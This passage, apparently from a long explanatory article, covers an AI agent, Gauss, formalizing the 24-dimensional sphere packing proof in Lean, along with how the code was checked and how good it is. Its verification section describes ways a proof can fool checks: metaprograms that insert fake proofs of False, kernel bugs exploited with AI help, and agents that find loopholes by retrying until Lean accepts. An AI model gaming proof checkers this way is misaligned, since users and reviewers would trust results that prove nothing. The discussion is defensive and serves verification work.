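ψ_I = (7θ01²⁰θ10⁸ + 7θ01²⁴θ10⁴ + 2θ01²⁸) / Δ²

and build b from it exactly as Viazovska did. The magic function is

f(x) = −(πi/113,218,560) a(x) − (i/(262,080π)) b(x)

Each of the two terms has slope −1/32,760 at r = 2. These slopes add in f, so f crosses zero there. They cancel in f̂, which touches zero at that point without crossing it.

| | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
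|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between centres | √2 | 2 |
| Distances where f and f̂ must be zero | √2, √4, √6, … | √4, √6, √8, … |
| Weight of the form behind a | 0 | −8 |
| Weight of the form behind b | −2 | −10 |
| Value of f at √2 | 0 | 1/156 |
| Inequalities left to check | 2 | 3 |

### The third inequality

Two of the inequalities correspond to those in dimension 8. With ψ_S(z) = z¹⁰ψ_I(−1/z), the sign of f beyond r = 2 depends on

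φ(it) + (432/π²) ψ_S(it) < 0 for all t > 0

On the imaginary axis, ψ_S is minus a sum of positive terms, so proving φ(it) < 0 is enough. The sign of f̂ depends on the harder inequality φ(it) > (432/π²) ψ_S(it).

In dimension 8, the second inequality determines the sign of ĝ at every positive distance r, but in dimension 24 it does so only for r > √2. The formula for f̂ is sin²(πr²/2) times the integral of B(t)e^(−πr²t) over t. Since B(t) grows roughly like t e^(2πt)/39, the integral diverges for r ≤ √2. The formula also could not hold at r = √2 because the sine factor is zero there but f̂ is nonzero.

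Cohn and colleagues handle the remaining range by splitting off the fastest-growing part of B for t ≥ 1,

D(t) = t e^(2πt)/39 − 10 e^(2πt)/(117π)

For r > √2, its integral from 1 to infinity is

e^(−π(r² − 2)) · [(10 − 3π)(2 − r²) + 3] / (117π²(r² − 2)²)

This expression still makes sense for r < √2, where it gives the correct contribution to f̂. It is positive there because 10 > 3π. The rest of B is small enough to integrate at every positive distance, so the proof only needs B(t) > D(t) for t ≥ 1.

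A computer then checks all three inequalities in exact arithmetic. Cohn and colleagues multiply each one by Δ², which keeps the coefficients from growing too fast, and drop all terms from q⁵⁰ onwards. For t ≥ 1, q is less than 1/535, and the dropped terms add up to at most 10^(−50) q⁶. They replace π and the remaining factors of t with bounds, which leaves a polynomial in q or √q with rational coefficients. They then use Sturm's theorem, which counts a polynomial's roots in an interval, to confirm that the polynomial never changes sign. For t ≤ 1, they first replace t with 1/t.

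The calculation is easy to repeat in any computer algebra system, but Lean does not accept another program's output as a proof. A formal proof has to do the calculation in Lean, use a certificate that Lean can check, or prove the inequalities differently. Lee's algebraic method, which the human project had chosen for dimension 8, also works in dimension 24. Math, Inc.'s announcement does not specify which approach Gauss used.

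### Density and uniqueness

The 2016 theorem combines the density result with the stronger claim that the Leech packing is the only optimal periodic one. Cohn and Kumar had already proved, in *Optimality and uniqueness of the Leech lattice among lattices*, that the Leech lattice is the only densest lattice in 24 dimensions, and that no packing of any kind could beat its density by more than a factor of 1 + 1.65 × 10^(−30). The 2016 proof used the magic function to close that gap and to extend uniqueness from lattices to periodic packings.

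The density result requires few facts about the Leech lattice. The function f bounds the density of every packing by π¹²/12!, and the proof of this bound doesn't involve a lattice. Showing that the Leech packing reaches the bound requires only that its points are at least 2 apart and that there is one point per unit of volume. Neither step uses the classification of the 24 lattices.

Uniqueness does need a fact from that classification. Suppose a periodic packing with separation 2 reaches the limit. Since f has no zeros beyond 2 except at the distances √(2k), all squared distances between centres are even integers. By the argument used for E8, the centres then form an even unimodular lattice. This identifies the lattice in dimension 8 but leaves 24 candidates in dimension 24. Of these, only the Leech lattice has no points of squared length 2, as the separation requires.

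Math, Inc. says the formal result certifies that the Leech lattice gives the densest possible arrangement. It does not claim in its announcement that this arrangement is unique, so it is safer to say that Gauss formalized the density theorem. The human team's definition of the sphere packing constant takes the dimension as an argument, so adapting the eight-dimensional statement to 24 dimensions requires little beyond defining the Leech packing.

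Uniqueness, as proved on paper, also gives some protection against a mistake in that definition. If Lean verifies that a periodic packing in 24 dimensions reaches the sphere packing constant, that packing must be the Leech packing, however the code defines it, provided the human-written definitions of packings and density are correct.

### From paper to Lean

Math, Inc. was already working on dimension 24 when Hariharan learned about dimension 8. According to the Lean community's history of the project, Jesse Han opened the meeting on 30 January 2026 with "We need your help with the 24-dimensional case." It is unclear what help he had in mind. Gauss produced a sorry-free proof for dimension 24 while the maintainers were still reviewing the eight-dimensional code. The company reports that the run took two weeks but gives no dates. It probably finished in February, since the company lists the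 complete formalization under that month.

Poiroux told Scientific American that Math, Inc. had given Gauss "the paper, nothing else". The paper is much less detailed than a blueprint because Cohn and colleagues wrote it for readers who knew Viazovska's paper. They refer to "essentially the same estimates" in her paper for the bounds showing that a and b are Schwartz functions. They take the last step of the uniqueness proof from Cohn and Elkies, and they refer readers to a textbook for the Leech lattice instead of constructing it.

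Much of what the paper borrows from Viazovska was already in Lean by then. The project had definitions of packings and density for every dimension, and it had the Eisenstein series, Δ, the theta functions and their transformation rules. The Cohn-Elkies bound applies in any dimension. The contours also have the same shape in both proofs, so Gauss's method for the awkward point on the real line should work again with φ in place of φ₀. Math, Inc. counts dimension 24 as an addition to the existing code, which suggests that Gauss reused at least some of it, but the announcement doesn't specify how much.

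The Leech lattice was different, because the blueprint covered only dimension 8. One standard construction starts from the Golay code, a set of 4,096 lists of 24 zeros and ones. Adding two of the lists modulo 2 gives another list in the set, and every list contains 0, 8, 12, 16 or 24 ones. The Leech lattice consists of all points

(1/√8)(m·**1** + 2c + 4y)

where **1** is the list of 24 ones, m is an integer, c is in the Golay code, and y is a list of 24 integers whose sum has the same parity as m.

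To prove that the shortest nonzero points have squared length 4, one has to show that the squares of the coordinates, before dividing by √8, add up to at least 32:

- If m is even, we can take m = 0, because other even values give the same points. If c is zero, the point is 4y, and since the entries of y have an even sum, their squares add up to at least 2. That gives at least 16 × 2 = 32.
- If m is even and c is not zero, at least eight coordinates are even but not divisible by 4. Each contributes at least 4, which again gives 32.
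- If m is odd, all 24 coordinates are odd. They can't all be 1 or −1, because the sum of y would then have the wrong parity. At least one has absolute value 3 or more, so the total is at least 23 + 9 = 32.

A reader can check this in a few minutes, but a Lean proof must also define the Golay code, establish the possible numbers of ones in its codewords, and show that the lattice has one point per unit of volume. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), which appeared about half a year after Gauss's proof, uses the Golay code to build the lattice and proves that it is even and unimodular with smallest squared length 4. It also covers the lattice's symmetry group, which has 8,315,553,613,086,720,000 elements and isn't needed for the density theorem.

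Without a blueprint, Gauss also had to split the proof into manageable pieces itself. Math, Inc. hasn't explained how Gauss does this, but *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable system called Archon. Its agent divides an informal proof into tasks, attempts them in Lean, revises the plan and stores what it has learned for later attempts. In tests on two research-level results, Archon formalized one without help and the other after a one-sentence hint. Gauss's task was on a different scale, but Archon shows that an agent can work without a human-written blueprint.

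### How long the proof is

The published line counts seem to contradict one another, mainly because they measure different things.

| Source | What the figure covers | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Hariharan and colleagues | Dimension 8, before and after compression | 80,000 and 60,000 |
| Math, Inc. | The project before dimension 24 | 70,000 |
| Poiroux, in Scientific American | Dimension 24 | about 120,000 |
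| Math, Inc. | Both dimensions | about 200,000 |
| EPFL | Dimension 24, as EPFL describes it | over 200,000 |
| Math, Inc. | Peak before refactoring | 500,000 |

Math, Inc.'s total of 200,000 lines includes 70,000 for dimension 8, which leaves 130,000 for dimension 24. That is close enough to Poiroux's 120,000, since all the figures are rounded. EPFL's number is almost certainly the total for both dimensions.

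The code must have peaked at 500,000 lines during the work on dimension 24, because the eight-dimensional code never exceeded 80,000 lines. If about 70,000 of the 500,000 lines were for dimension 8, the 24-dimensional proof once had about 430,000. Gauss then cut it by more than two-thirds, whereas the first compression of the eight-dimensional code removed only a quarter. The larger cut was likely possible because the agent, working without a plan, had proved the same facts repeatedly in different files, but the intermediate code that could confirm this is not public.

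Length is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics Gauss formalized. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) estimated how much shorter formal proofs could be if each repeated piece were proved once and reused. Mathlib achieves 73 percent of the possible saving, and a large collection of OpenAI's AI-written proofs achieves 31 percent. Gauss's code may differ from OpenAI's, but its drop from 500,000 lines to 200,000 suggests a similar tendency to repeat.

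### How much Gauss did by itself

Math, Inc. says that nobody wrote a plan for the 24-dimensional proof or gave mathematical help. Ju and colleagues also report that Gauss worked from the original paper, but they cite the company, so this is not independent evidence. For dimension 8, Poiroux answered detailed questions about what people had asked Gauss to do. The announcement for dimension 24 doesn't give similar details, and the company's claims don't rule out requests to upgrade or tidy the code.

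Even without such requests, the phrase "only the paper" leaves out the human-written code already in the project and Mathlib, which contains over 267,000 theorems by Ju and colleagues' count.

The finished eight-dimensional proof was probably even more useful. The two papers match almost step by step for most of the argument, so an agent could take a Lean file about φ₀, replace the function and the powers of z, and see which proofs broke. Unlike a blueprint, which may have gaps, the eight-dimensional code had every step in a form that Lean had already accepted, so Gauss may have had better guidance for the shared parts in dimension 24 than in dimension 8.

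The best evidence that Gauss worked independently comes from the parts with no counterpart in dimension 8: the Leech lattice, the cancelled zero at √2, and the extra inequality for distances below √2. These are a modest share of the mathematics, and the 2016 paper explains the last two clearly. But Gauss had to recognize that the lattice was missing, find or devise a construction, and fit it to definitions other people had written, and it had not needed to do anything like that in dimension 8.

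A paper from a field with little Lean code would be a harder test. Poiroux told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas of mathematics, and that Math, Inc. could not yet formalize proofs in those areas.

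## How was the code checked, and what does passing the check prove?

The maintainers of the human project learned of Gauss's eight-dimensional proof 24 days before the announcement and spent that time reviewing the code in a private repository. Their checks give strong evidence that the human-written Lean statement of the theorem has a valid proof, but they don't show that Gauss's proof is the same as Viazovska's.

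### The checks before the announcement

According to the Lean community history, the maintainers confirmed that Gauss had changed none of their definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked quickly for metaprogramming tricks. David Renshaw, an engineer at the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics who already contributed to the project, then did several manual checks and ran the program lean4checker on the code.

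Lean had already compiled the code without errors, but a project can compile and still fail to prove what it appears to prove. Each check covers a different way for this to happen:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare definitions with the originals | A theorem that looks the same but has a new meaning | Mistakes in the originals |
| List the axioms | Gaps and extra assumptions | Statements added without the kernel's approval |
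| Search for metaprogramming tricks | Code that interferes with Lean as it runs | Tricks that a quick search overlooks |
| Run lean4checker | Statements the kernel never checked | Bugs in the kernel, changed meanings |

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which roughly allow users to treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as equal after gluing them together. A command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list also shows if an earlier result that the theorem uses still contains a sorry. This matters because the editor shows its usual tick marks beside the theorem even then, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains.

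The list would also expose an invented axiom, such as b̂ = −b, the identity the human team had not yet proved. It shows whether a proof relies on unchecked output from compiled code. That shortcut could be convenient for long calculations like the one behind the 24-dimensional inequalities, but anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as its small kernel.

Metaprograms are programs that run inside Lean while it processes a file. Tactics are metaprograms, and Gauss had edited one of them, norm_numI. Limperg (2023) showed that a metaprogram of about a dozen lines can write a fake proof of False directly into Lean's record of established results, without sending it to the kernel. False is the statement that should have no proof, and anything follows from it. Lean treats everything in the record as already checked by the kernel, so later proofs can use the fake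 result, and the list of axioms shows nothing unusual.

The tool lean4checker, which now comes with Lean, catches this by running the compiled declarations through Lean's kernel again. According to Lean's *Deprecated* notice for the tool, it is not an external verifier because it uses Lean's own kernel.

None of these tools checks whether a definition has the right meaning. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) gives an example in which one line redefines + on the natural numbers as multiplication. Lean then accepts the theorem 1 + 0 = 0, because 1 × 0 is 0. The theorem passes lean4checker and the axiom check, and Lean still displays it as 1 + 0 = 0. Similarly, if the sphere-packing code gave every ball radius zero, every packing would have density 0, and the main theorem would state only that 0 = 0. The maintainers' comparison of definitions protects against this.

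The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental errors, from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This caution makes sense even if the AI has no intention to deceive, because an agent that keeps trying until Lean accepts its code may find a loophole instead of a proof.

The guide recommends a stricter tool, comparator, to guard against malicious proofs. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed environment where the code can do no damage. Outside the sandbox, it runs the exported proof through the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the trusted file. The guide considers this necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. The maintainers don't mention using comparator, but they did part of the same check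 by hand when they compared the definitions.

### Bugs in the kernel

All these checks rely on the kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people found several bugs in it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin discovered with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to prove False, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks already worked.

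A more serious bug became public three days after that release. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a sorry-free "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1. Kumar's AI-assisted code exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, because that version had an unrelated bug. Comparator gave no protection either, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the formal report.

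Another bug affected Lean 4.28.0, the version Gauss had upgraded the sphere-packing code to. The Lean Kernel Arena tests proof checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and its *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a false proof that this version accepts. The kernel used hashes, short numbers calculated from expressions, to compare those expressions quickly. The false proof contains expressions chosen so that their hashes match at one stage of the check and differ at another. Most of the independent kernels in the test reject this proof, and so does the current official kernel.

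These bugs are a weak reason to doubt the sphere-packing proof. The Collatz exploit had to bypass the part of Lean that normally catches the error, and the hash exploit needed carefully chosen expressions, so ordinary mathematical code is unlikely to trigger either bug by accident. Nothing suggests that Gauss's code does. Checking the code with an up-to-date independent kernel would reduce the remaining risk, but the maintainers don't mention doing this. Aryal, who is outside the project, did recompile the code in Lean for the October 2026 study of AI-written proofs.

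### What a reader has to audit

People still have to decide whether the theorem means what it should, but they don't have to read the proof to do so. The main theorem equates SpherePackingConstant 8 with E8Packing.density. Besides the definition of a packing, the left side depends on four short definitions, shown here with comments:

```lean
-- the balls: one around each centre, with half the separation as radius
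abbrev SpherePacking.balls (S : SpherePacking d) :
    Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d)) :=
  -- ⋃ means "the union of"
  ⋃ x : S.centers, Metric.ball x (S.separation / 2)

-- the share of a large ball of radius R that they cover
def SpherePacking.finiteDensity (S : SpherePacking d) (R : ℝ) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  -- covered volume divided by total volume
  volume (S.balls ∩ ball 0 R) / (volume (ball 0 R))

-- the lim sup of that share as R grows
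def SpherePacking.density (S : SpherePacking d) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  limsup S.finiteDensity atTop

-- the least upper bound of the densities of all packings
def SpherePackingConstant (d : ℕ) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  ⨆ S : SpherePacking d, S.density
```

The right side adds the definitions of a periodic packing, the E8 lattice and the E8 packing. That makes about eight definitions to read, compared with 60,000 lines of code. These definitions rely on Mathlib's definitions of distance, volume and limits, which many other projects have tested by using them.

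The proof uses many other definitions, including those of the magic function, but mistakes in them can't change what the main theorem means. If Gauss had defined one of the proof's auxiliary functions with the wrong sign, the lemmas that needed the correct sign would probably fail, and Lean would not accept the theorem. If the proof worked anyway, the theorem would still hold.

It therefore matters who wrote the definitions in the statement. People wrote them, as Birkbeck concluded in Hariharan's discussion thread. Birkbeck relied on an AI tool to count Gauss's 161 mostly minor additions, but an error in that count would matter little because the maintainers had separately confirmed that the original definitions were unchanged.

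Anyone auditing the theorem also has to find the right copy. Three days after the announcement, Martin Dvořák found that the main theorem on the project's main branch still ended in `sorry`. Birkbeck directed Dvořák to the pull request containing Gauss's code. Explanations in ordinary language can also mislead. Lean's *Sphere Packing in R^8* prints the definitions in words beside the code, but the wording repeats the error in the project's paper and gives the balls twice their proper radius.

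The standard cautionary example is an early formalization of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of odd primes. It was written in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and defined "prime" in a way that no number satisfied. DeDeo and Duede recount that the formal proof followed the informal one, but the formal theorem was true only because, under that definition, there were no primes for which it could fail.

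Similar errors still occur. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an olympiad problem from CombiBench, a set of test problems for AI provers, about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version required that no number below N, mistakenly including 0, be a period. Shifting any word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no word met the requirement and the theorem was trivial to prove. The error has since been corrected.

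*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case that was harder to spot, in a formula about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. A translation of the Lean statement back into ordinary language had seemed faithful, but a review of the proof showed that two of the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. The project now tests for this by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the old proof still compiles, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

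The sphere-packing theorem can't fail in quite this way because it has no assumptions. The closest equivalent would be a definition of "packing" that nothing satisfies, but the E8 packing satisfies it. If the definition were too loose and allowed balls to overlap, some packings would fill all of space. The sphere packing constant would then be 1, and the main theorem would be false.

Mistakes that affect both sides of the equation equally, such as a wrong radius, are the most likely to go unnoticed. The theorem doesn't mention the number π⁴/384, so a useful further test is to prove in Lean that E8Packing.density equals π⁴/384, since a radius of zero would give a density of 0 and doubled radii would give 1.

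The 24-dimensional code needs a separate audit because the maintainers describe these checks only for the eight-dimensional code, and their blueprint had no Leech packing to compare a new definition with. The uniqueness of the Leech packing offers some protection, but a reader should still examine how the code defines it.

### Does the code contain Viazovska's proof?

A theorem can have many proofs, and Lean will accept any valid one. EPFL describes formal verification as translating every step of the reasoning into a language that software can check. DeDeo and Duede argue that separate evidence is needed to show that the formal proof corresponds to the original reasoning. On what they call the thin reading, a formalization shows only that the theorem has some formal proof, while on the thick reading it confirms a particular informal proof.

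They illustrate the difference with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers from 1 to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime, which contradicts the choice of N. The theorem is true, but M doesn't have to be prime. For N = 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. A correct proof uses a prime factor of M instead. Verifying that correct proof in Lean doesn't show whether the faulty one works.

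DeDeo and Duede set two criteria for a formal proof to correspond to an informal one:

- *Adequate representation*: the formal statement and its definitions capture the meaning of the original theorem.
- *Tracking*: each step of the original proof matches one or more formal steps, and the same steps depend on one another.

The proof of quadratic reciprocity met the tracking criterion but failed on representation. A formal proof of Viazovska's theorem based on a completely different idea would meet the representation criterion but fail on tracking.

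Tracking is usually harder to judge. A reader can put a formal statement into words fairly easily, but a single tactic may assemble a long argument that is almost unreadable. Formalizers make this easier by splitting proofs into many small statements that people can compare with the paper. The formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, for example, has at least 910 declarations, while the paper it follows has 17 labelled results.

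DeDeo and Duede describe three ways to gather evidence of a match. None is conclusive, but they can fail for different reasons, so agreement among them is more convincing than any one alone.

The structural route is to compare the two proofs part by part. Thomas Browning tried this on the day of the announcement by looking for two files about the eigenfunction property, but Gauss's pull request had replaced them with folders. Bhavik Mehta then found where the new code proved the step for b, with the identity b̂ = −b just below it. That part of the blueprint has a clear counterpart in Gauss's code, but someone would have to repeat the search for every other part.

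The causal route is to check whether the informal proof led to the formal one. In general it did, because Gauss started from the blueprint and the team's code. It is harder to know whether a particular paragraph led to a particular lemma, since Math, Inc. has not released the intermediate history.

The explanatory route is to ask whether either proof helps people understand the other. Gauss's correction of a misprint in Viazovska's paper is a small example. Renshaw hoped for much more and suggested that the project's leaders write a commentary on the code, as chess experts had done for the games of the AI program AlphaZero.

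Even if Gauss's code matched the project's blueprint completely, it would not verify Viazovska's original proof in full. Hariharan and colleagues explain that the project aimed to formalize the blueprint's modified argument, which uses Lee's proof of the two inequalities instead of Viazovska's. They also report that how closely the code matches the intended proof "is still being investigated" because there is so much code. No later review of the match seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Aryal measured the size and structure of the formal proofs but did not compare them with the blueprint.

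### Does the route matter?

A reader who accepts the definitions and trusts the kernel has no further reason to doubt that E8 gives the densest packing, however Gauss proved it. Live Science's opinion article *AI just verified a proof* describes the results as certified to a level of certainty that human referees could not reach unaided. This is largely right about the theorem itself, but calling the theorem certain is slightly too strong, because people check the definitions by reading and testing them, and can occasionally miss a mistake.

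But mathematicians already believed the theorem, so Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless". DeDeo and Duede make a related point with two imaginary proofs of one theorem, a clumsy one that everyone trusts and an elegant one that nobody has fully checked. A formal proof that doesn't follow the elegant argument only confirms that the theorem is true, which mathematicians already knew.

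Avigad's judgement seems too harsh if it is about verification alone, because Gauss's code proves the final theorem and also many of the intermediate claims on which Viazovska's argument depends, for functions that people had defined. For instance, Lean has verified that â = a and b̂ = −b for the human team's a and b. Those identities hold even though Gauss handled the contours in a way the published paper does not spell out.

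The open question is therefore mostly whether Gauss followed Viazovska's reasoning inside individual lemmas. If Gauss proved a lemma differently, Lean has confirmed the lemma but not her argument for it. The difference matters little for a proof that experts have studied since 2016. It would matter more for a new proof that nobody had read closely, because an AI system could verify the theorem by another method and leave a mistake in the original argument undiscovered.

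## How good is the code, and what work was left?

Gauss's code proves the eight-dimensional theorem, but the maintainers of the human project did not think it was ready to merge into their repository. In the Lean community history, they praise its scale, mathematical sophistication and even its quality, but say it is "still not quite where we'd like it to be". In a talk at Tsinghua University in April 2026, Loeffler similarly called the code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

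These judgements are about how easily people can read, repair and reuse the code, and the kernel checks none of that. Math, Inc. lists the growing line counts of its projects as a measure of scale, but each added line is also one that a maintainer may have to fix later.

### Long proofs and tiny lemmas

The results in Gauss's code vary widely in difficulty. Hariharan and colleagues found very complex proofs that run for hundreds of lines and separate proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. A person would normally use a tactic to prove such a fact within a larger proof.

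Gauss also proved special cases of results that Mathlib already had. For example, Mathlib has a general formula for the Fourier transform of a bell curve, but Gauss proved it again for particular widths. Within its own files, Gauss often repeated the same pattern of steps where a person would have turned the pattern into a lemma.

Both extremes cause trouble later. Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and a proof can break when someone renames a lemma or a tactic starts to behave differently. The purpose of a broken line is usually clear in a five-line proof, but someone repairing a proof of several hundred lines may have to reconstruct much of the argument first. Long proofs also take longer to compile, and duplicated results give people more to search and maintain.

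Even the first clean-up was harder for Gauss than generating the proof, and the team concludes that the next challenge for autoformalization is writing reusable, high-quality code. The clean-up was probably harder because Gauss had less feedback to work with. Lean can check whether a proof works, but no program can check whether a lemma is general enough or has the name a future reader will look for.

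### Definitions without lemmas

Most of the 161 definitions Gauss added have no API of basic lemmas. In Hariharan's discussion thread, Birkbeck cited `bContourWeight`, which is only a name for the function e^(πiuz). Buzzard replied that such definitions may help to organize the code but arguably make proofs harder, because the only way to prove anything about them is to unfold them.

Birkbeck joked that an AI may not mind unfolding things all the time. That is a fair point if only AI systems will ever work on the code, but an API also helps keep proofs working when definitions change. If later proofs rely only on a definition's basic lemmas, someone who replaces it with a better one only has to prove those lemmas again. But any proof that unfolds the definition may break, and maintainers then have to repair each broken proof separately.

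The one definition that Birkbeck had found with a basic API, the cusp width, had a different problem. The symmetries of a modular form can be written as 2×2 matrices, where the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) sends z to (az + b)/(cz + d). The cusp width of a group of these matrices is the increase in z after which its forms repeat. It is 1 for the full group of integer matrices with determinant 1, and can be larger for a smaller group. For Γ(2), the group that Viazovska uses in b, it is 2, so those forms have expansions in powers of e^(πiz) instead of e^(2πiz).

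Gauss defined it like this, slightly simplified:

```lean
def cuspWidth : ℝ := (G Γ).strictWidthInfty
```

Here Γ is a group of integer matrices, `G Γ` is the same group with its entries treated as real numbers, and `strictWidthInfty` is a width that Mathlib already defines. Gauss then proved that the width is positive if Γ has finite index, that a shift by the width is a symmetry in Γ, and that this shift is also a symmetry in the full group. The proofs are short because they mostly unfold the new name and apply Mathlib's lemmas.

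Mathlib's definition is more general than Gauss's because it allows groups of matrices with real entries. For example, if φ is a modular form for the full modular group, then φ(z/3) repeats when z increases by 3, so its symmetry group has width 3. That group also contains the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1/3, 1), which is not an integer matrix, so only Mathlib's definition applies to the group.

Merging `cuspWidth` would also leave the project with two names for the same number, and people would have to translate lemmas about one into lemmas about the other. Loeffler explained in the talk why specialists try to avoid this. In Lean, an integer matrix and the same matrix with real entries are different objects, and moving between them requires a conversion, shown as an upward arrow. The theory of modular forms uses at least five nested groups of matrices, and Loeffler complained of expressions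 with four arrows in a row. The remedy was to state results for the largest group from the start.

Gauss did not need to do that, because integer matrices were enough for the theorem it was proving. Birkbeck thought that current AI systems have difficulty working more generally than their immediate goal requires.

### Counting what the proofs waste

The reviewers read only parts of a very large codebase, so their examples don't show how common the faults are. The October 2026 study by Aryal measures one kind of waste across thousands of proofs. It defines a proof's size as the number of steps in its proof term, the complete proof that Lean builds from the tactics and passes to the kernel.

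Many proofs establish an intermediate claim and then use it. Logicians call this a cut. Here is a small example, adapted from one of Aryal's:

```lean
example (x y z : ℕ) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := le_trans hxy hyz   -- the intermediate claim
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz            -- its only use
```

The claim x ≤ z can be removed by putting its proof directly where it is used:

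```lean
example (x y z : ℕ) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 :=
  Nat.le_succ_of_le (le_trans hxy hyz)
```

The second version is smaller, because naming a claim costs something and this one is used only once. A claim saves space only if the proof uses it repeatedly. Suppose a claim has a proof of p steps and is used u times. Writing the proof out each time takes u·p steps. Naming the claim takes p steps for its proof, u steps to refer to it and one step to introduce the name. Naming therefore pays when

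u·p > p + u + 1

With one use it never pays. With three uses of a 20-step proof, it reduces 60 steps to 24.

Suppose a proof has 100 steps when every intermediate claim is written out in full, and 60 of them are the same 20-step argument repeated three times. An author who names this argument and reuses it shortens the proof to 64 steps, which is all the compression available. An author who writes the argument out each time gets no compression, and if that author also names some other claim and uses it only once, the proof grows to 102 steps, two more than it would have with no named claims.

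Aryal measures compression as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes, so halving a proof counts as one bit. The realized share is the total compression authors achieved, divided by the total they could have achieved by naming every repeated piece worth naming. A collection with one proof by each of the two authors above would have a realized share of 50 percent.

The study applies the same measurements to Mathlib, two human research projects and several collections of AI-written proofs. The human projects formalize Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and a method for turning a sphere inside out. The OpenAI figures come from 96 randomly chosen projects in the company's library.

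| | Mathlib | Human research code | OpenAI's library | Sphere packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 | 3,553 |
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% |
| Claims used more than once | 25% | 22% | 16% | 9% |
| Proofs larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Available compression realized | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| The same, in proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |

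The sphere-packing code does worst in the last four rows of the table. Many claims in its proofs save no space, and most of the useful repetition has no name. In another AI system's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition, claims lengthen an even larger share of the proofs (67 percent), but the solutions realize 30 percent of the available compression.

The last row is probably the fairest comparison. When a proof calls an automatic tactic such as "omega", the tactic writes its own justification into the proof term, often with a lot of repetition that no author could name. This happens in human code too. Mathlib's proof that the Cartan matrix of E8 has determinant 1, which means that E8 has one point per unit of volume, takes 561,653 steps when written out. Naming the repeated pieces would cut it to 21,052, but the repetition comes from a tactic. Excluding proofs that call these tactics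 brings human research code almost level with Mathlib, while the sphere-packing code stays far behind both. So the difference between a polished library and a project written to prove one theorem does not fully explain the gap.

### How much the figures mean

Most proofs have little repetition to remove, so a realized share of 14 percent is not as bad as it sounds. Aryal's averages imply that dropping the unhelpful claims and naming the useful ones would shrink a typical sphere-packing proof by about 20 percent, compared with about 10 percent in OpenAI's library, 5 percent in human research code and 2 percent in Mathlib. Only 3.2 percent of the sphere-packing proofs could be halved in size. Some of these savings would be hard to make because they are in the output of tactics.

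An intermediate claim can be worth having even when it makes a proof longer, because readers can see from it what the argument has established so far. Even in Mathlib, three-quarters of the claims are used only once. Gauss may have written so many for a different reason. If an agent states each step as a separate claim, Lean can report which one fails, which helps while the agent is searching for a proof. The claims then stay in the code unless something removes them. The low realized share is harder to justify, because repeating a long argument helps neither the reader nor the agent.

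On another measure, the sphere-packing code looks much more like human work. Aryal reduces every proof step to its general shape and counts how often each shape occurs. Two uses of the rule "if a = b and b = c, then a = c" count as the same shape, whatever a, b and c are. Aryal then compares how far each collection is from Mathlib with how far a random sample of Mathlib of the same size is from the rest. OpenAI's library is 5.8 times as far from Mathlib as the random sample is, human research code is 1.8 times as far, and the sphere-packing code is 1.4 times as far, the closest of the AI collections.

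This suggests that Gauss's individual steps are fairly ordinary and that the problem is how it arranges them. However, the multiples for small collections are imprecise, and the comparison doesn't account for differences in subject matter.

The sphere-packing repository also contains the human team's code, which probably makes the whole look more human. Aryal treats the repository, which covers both dimensions, as a single AI-written collection and doesn't report separate figures for the human team's code and Gauss's. People had produced about a tenth of the lines, some with AI help. If their code resembles other human research code, Gauss's own realized share is probably a little below 14 percent.

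The study also leaves out the 20 percent of sphere-packing theorems that no longer compiled with the versions of Lean and Mathlib that Aryal used. Longer proofs are more likely to break, so the study provides the least evidence about the very long proofs that bothered the maintainers most.

The losses are also evidence about the code's quality, since they show how fast it breaks without maintenance. Gauss had upgraded the project to Lean 4.28.0 by February, and Aryal compiled it with version 4.34.1 in a study dated 20 October. In the Carleson project, only 222 of 4,898 theorems (about 5 percent) failed. People were probably still updating that project, so the difference could reflect maintenance as much as who wrote the proofs.

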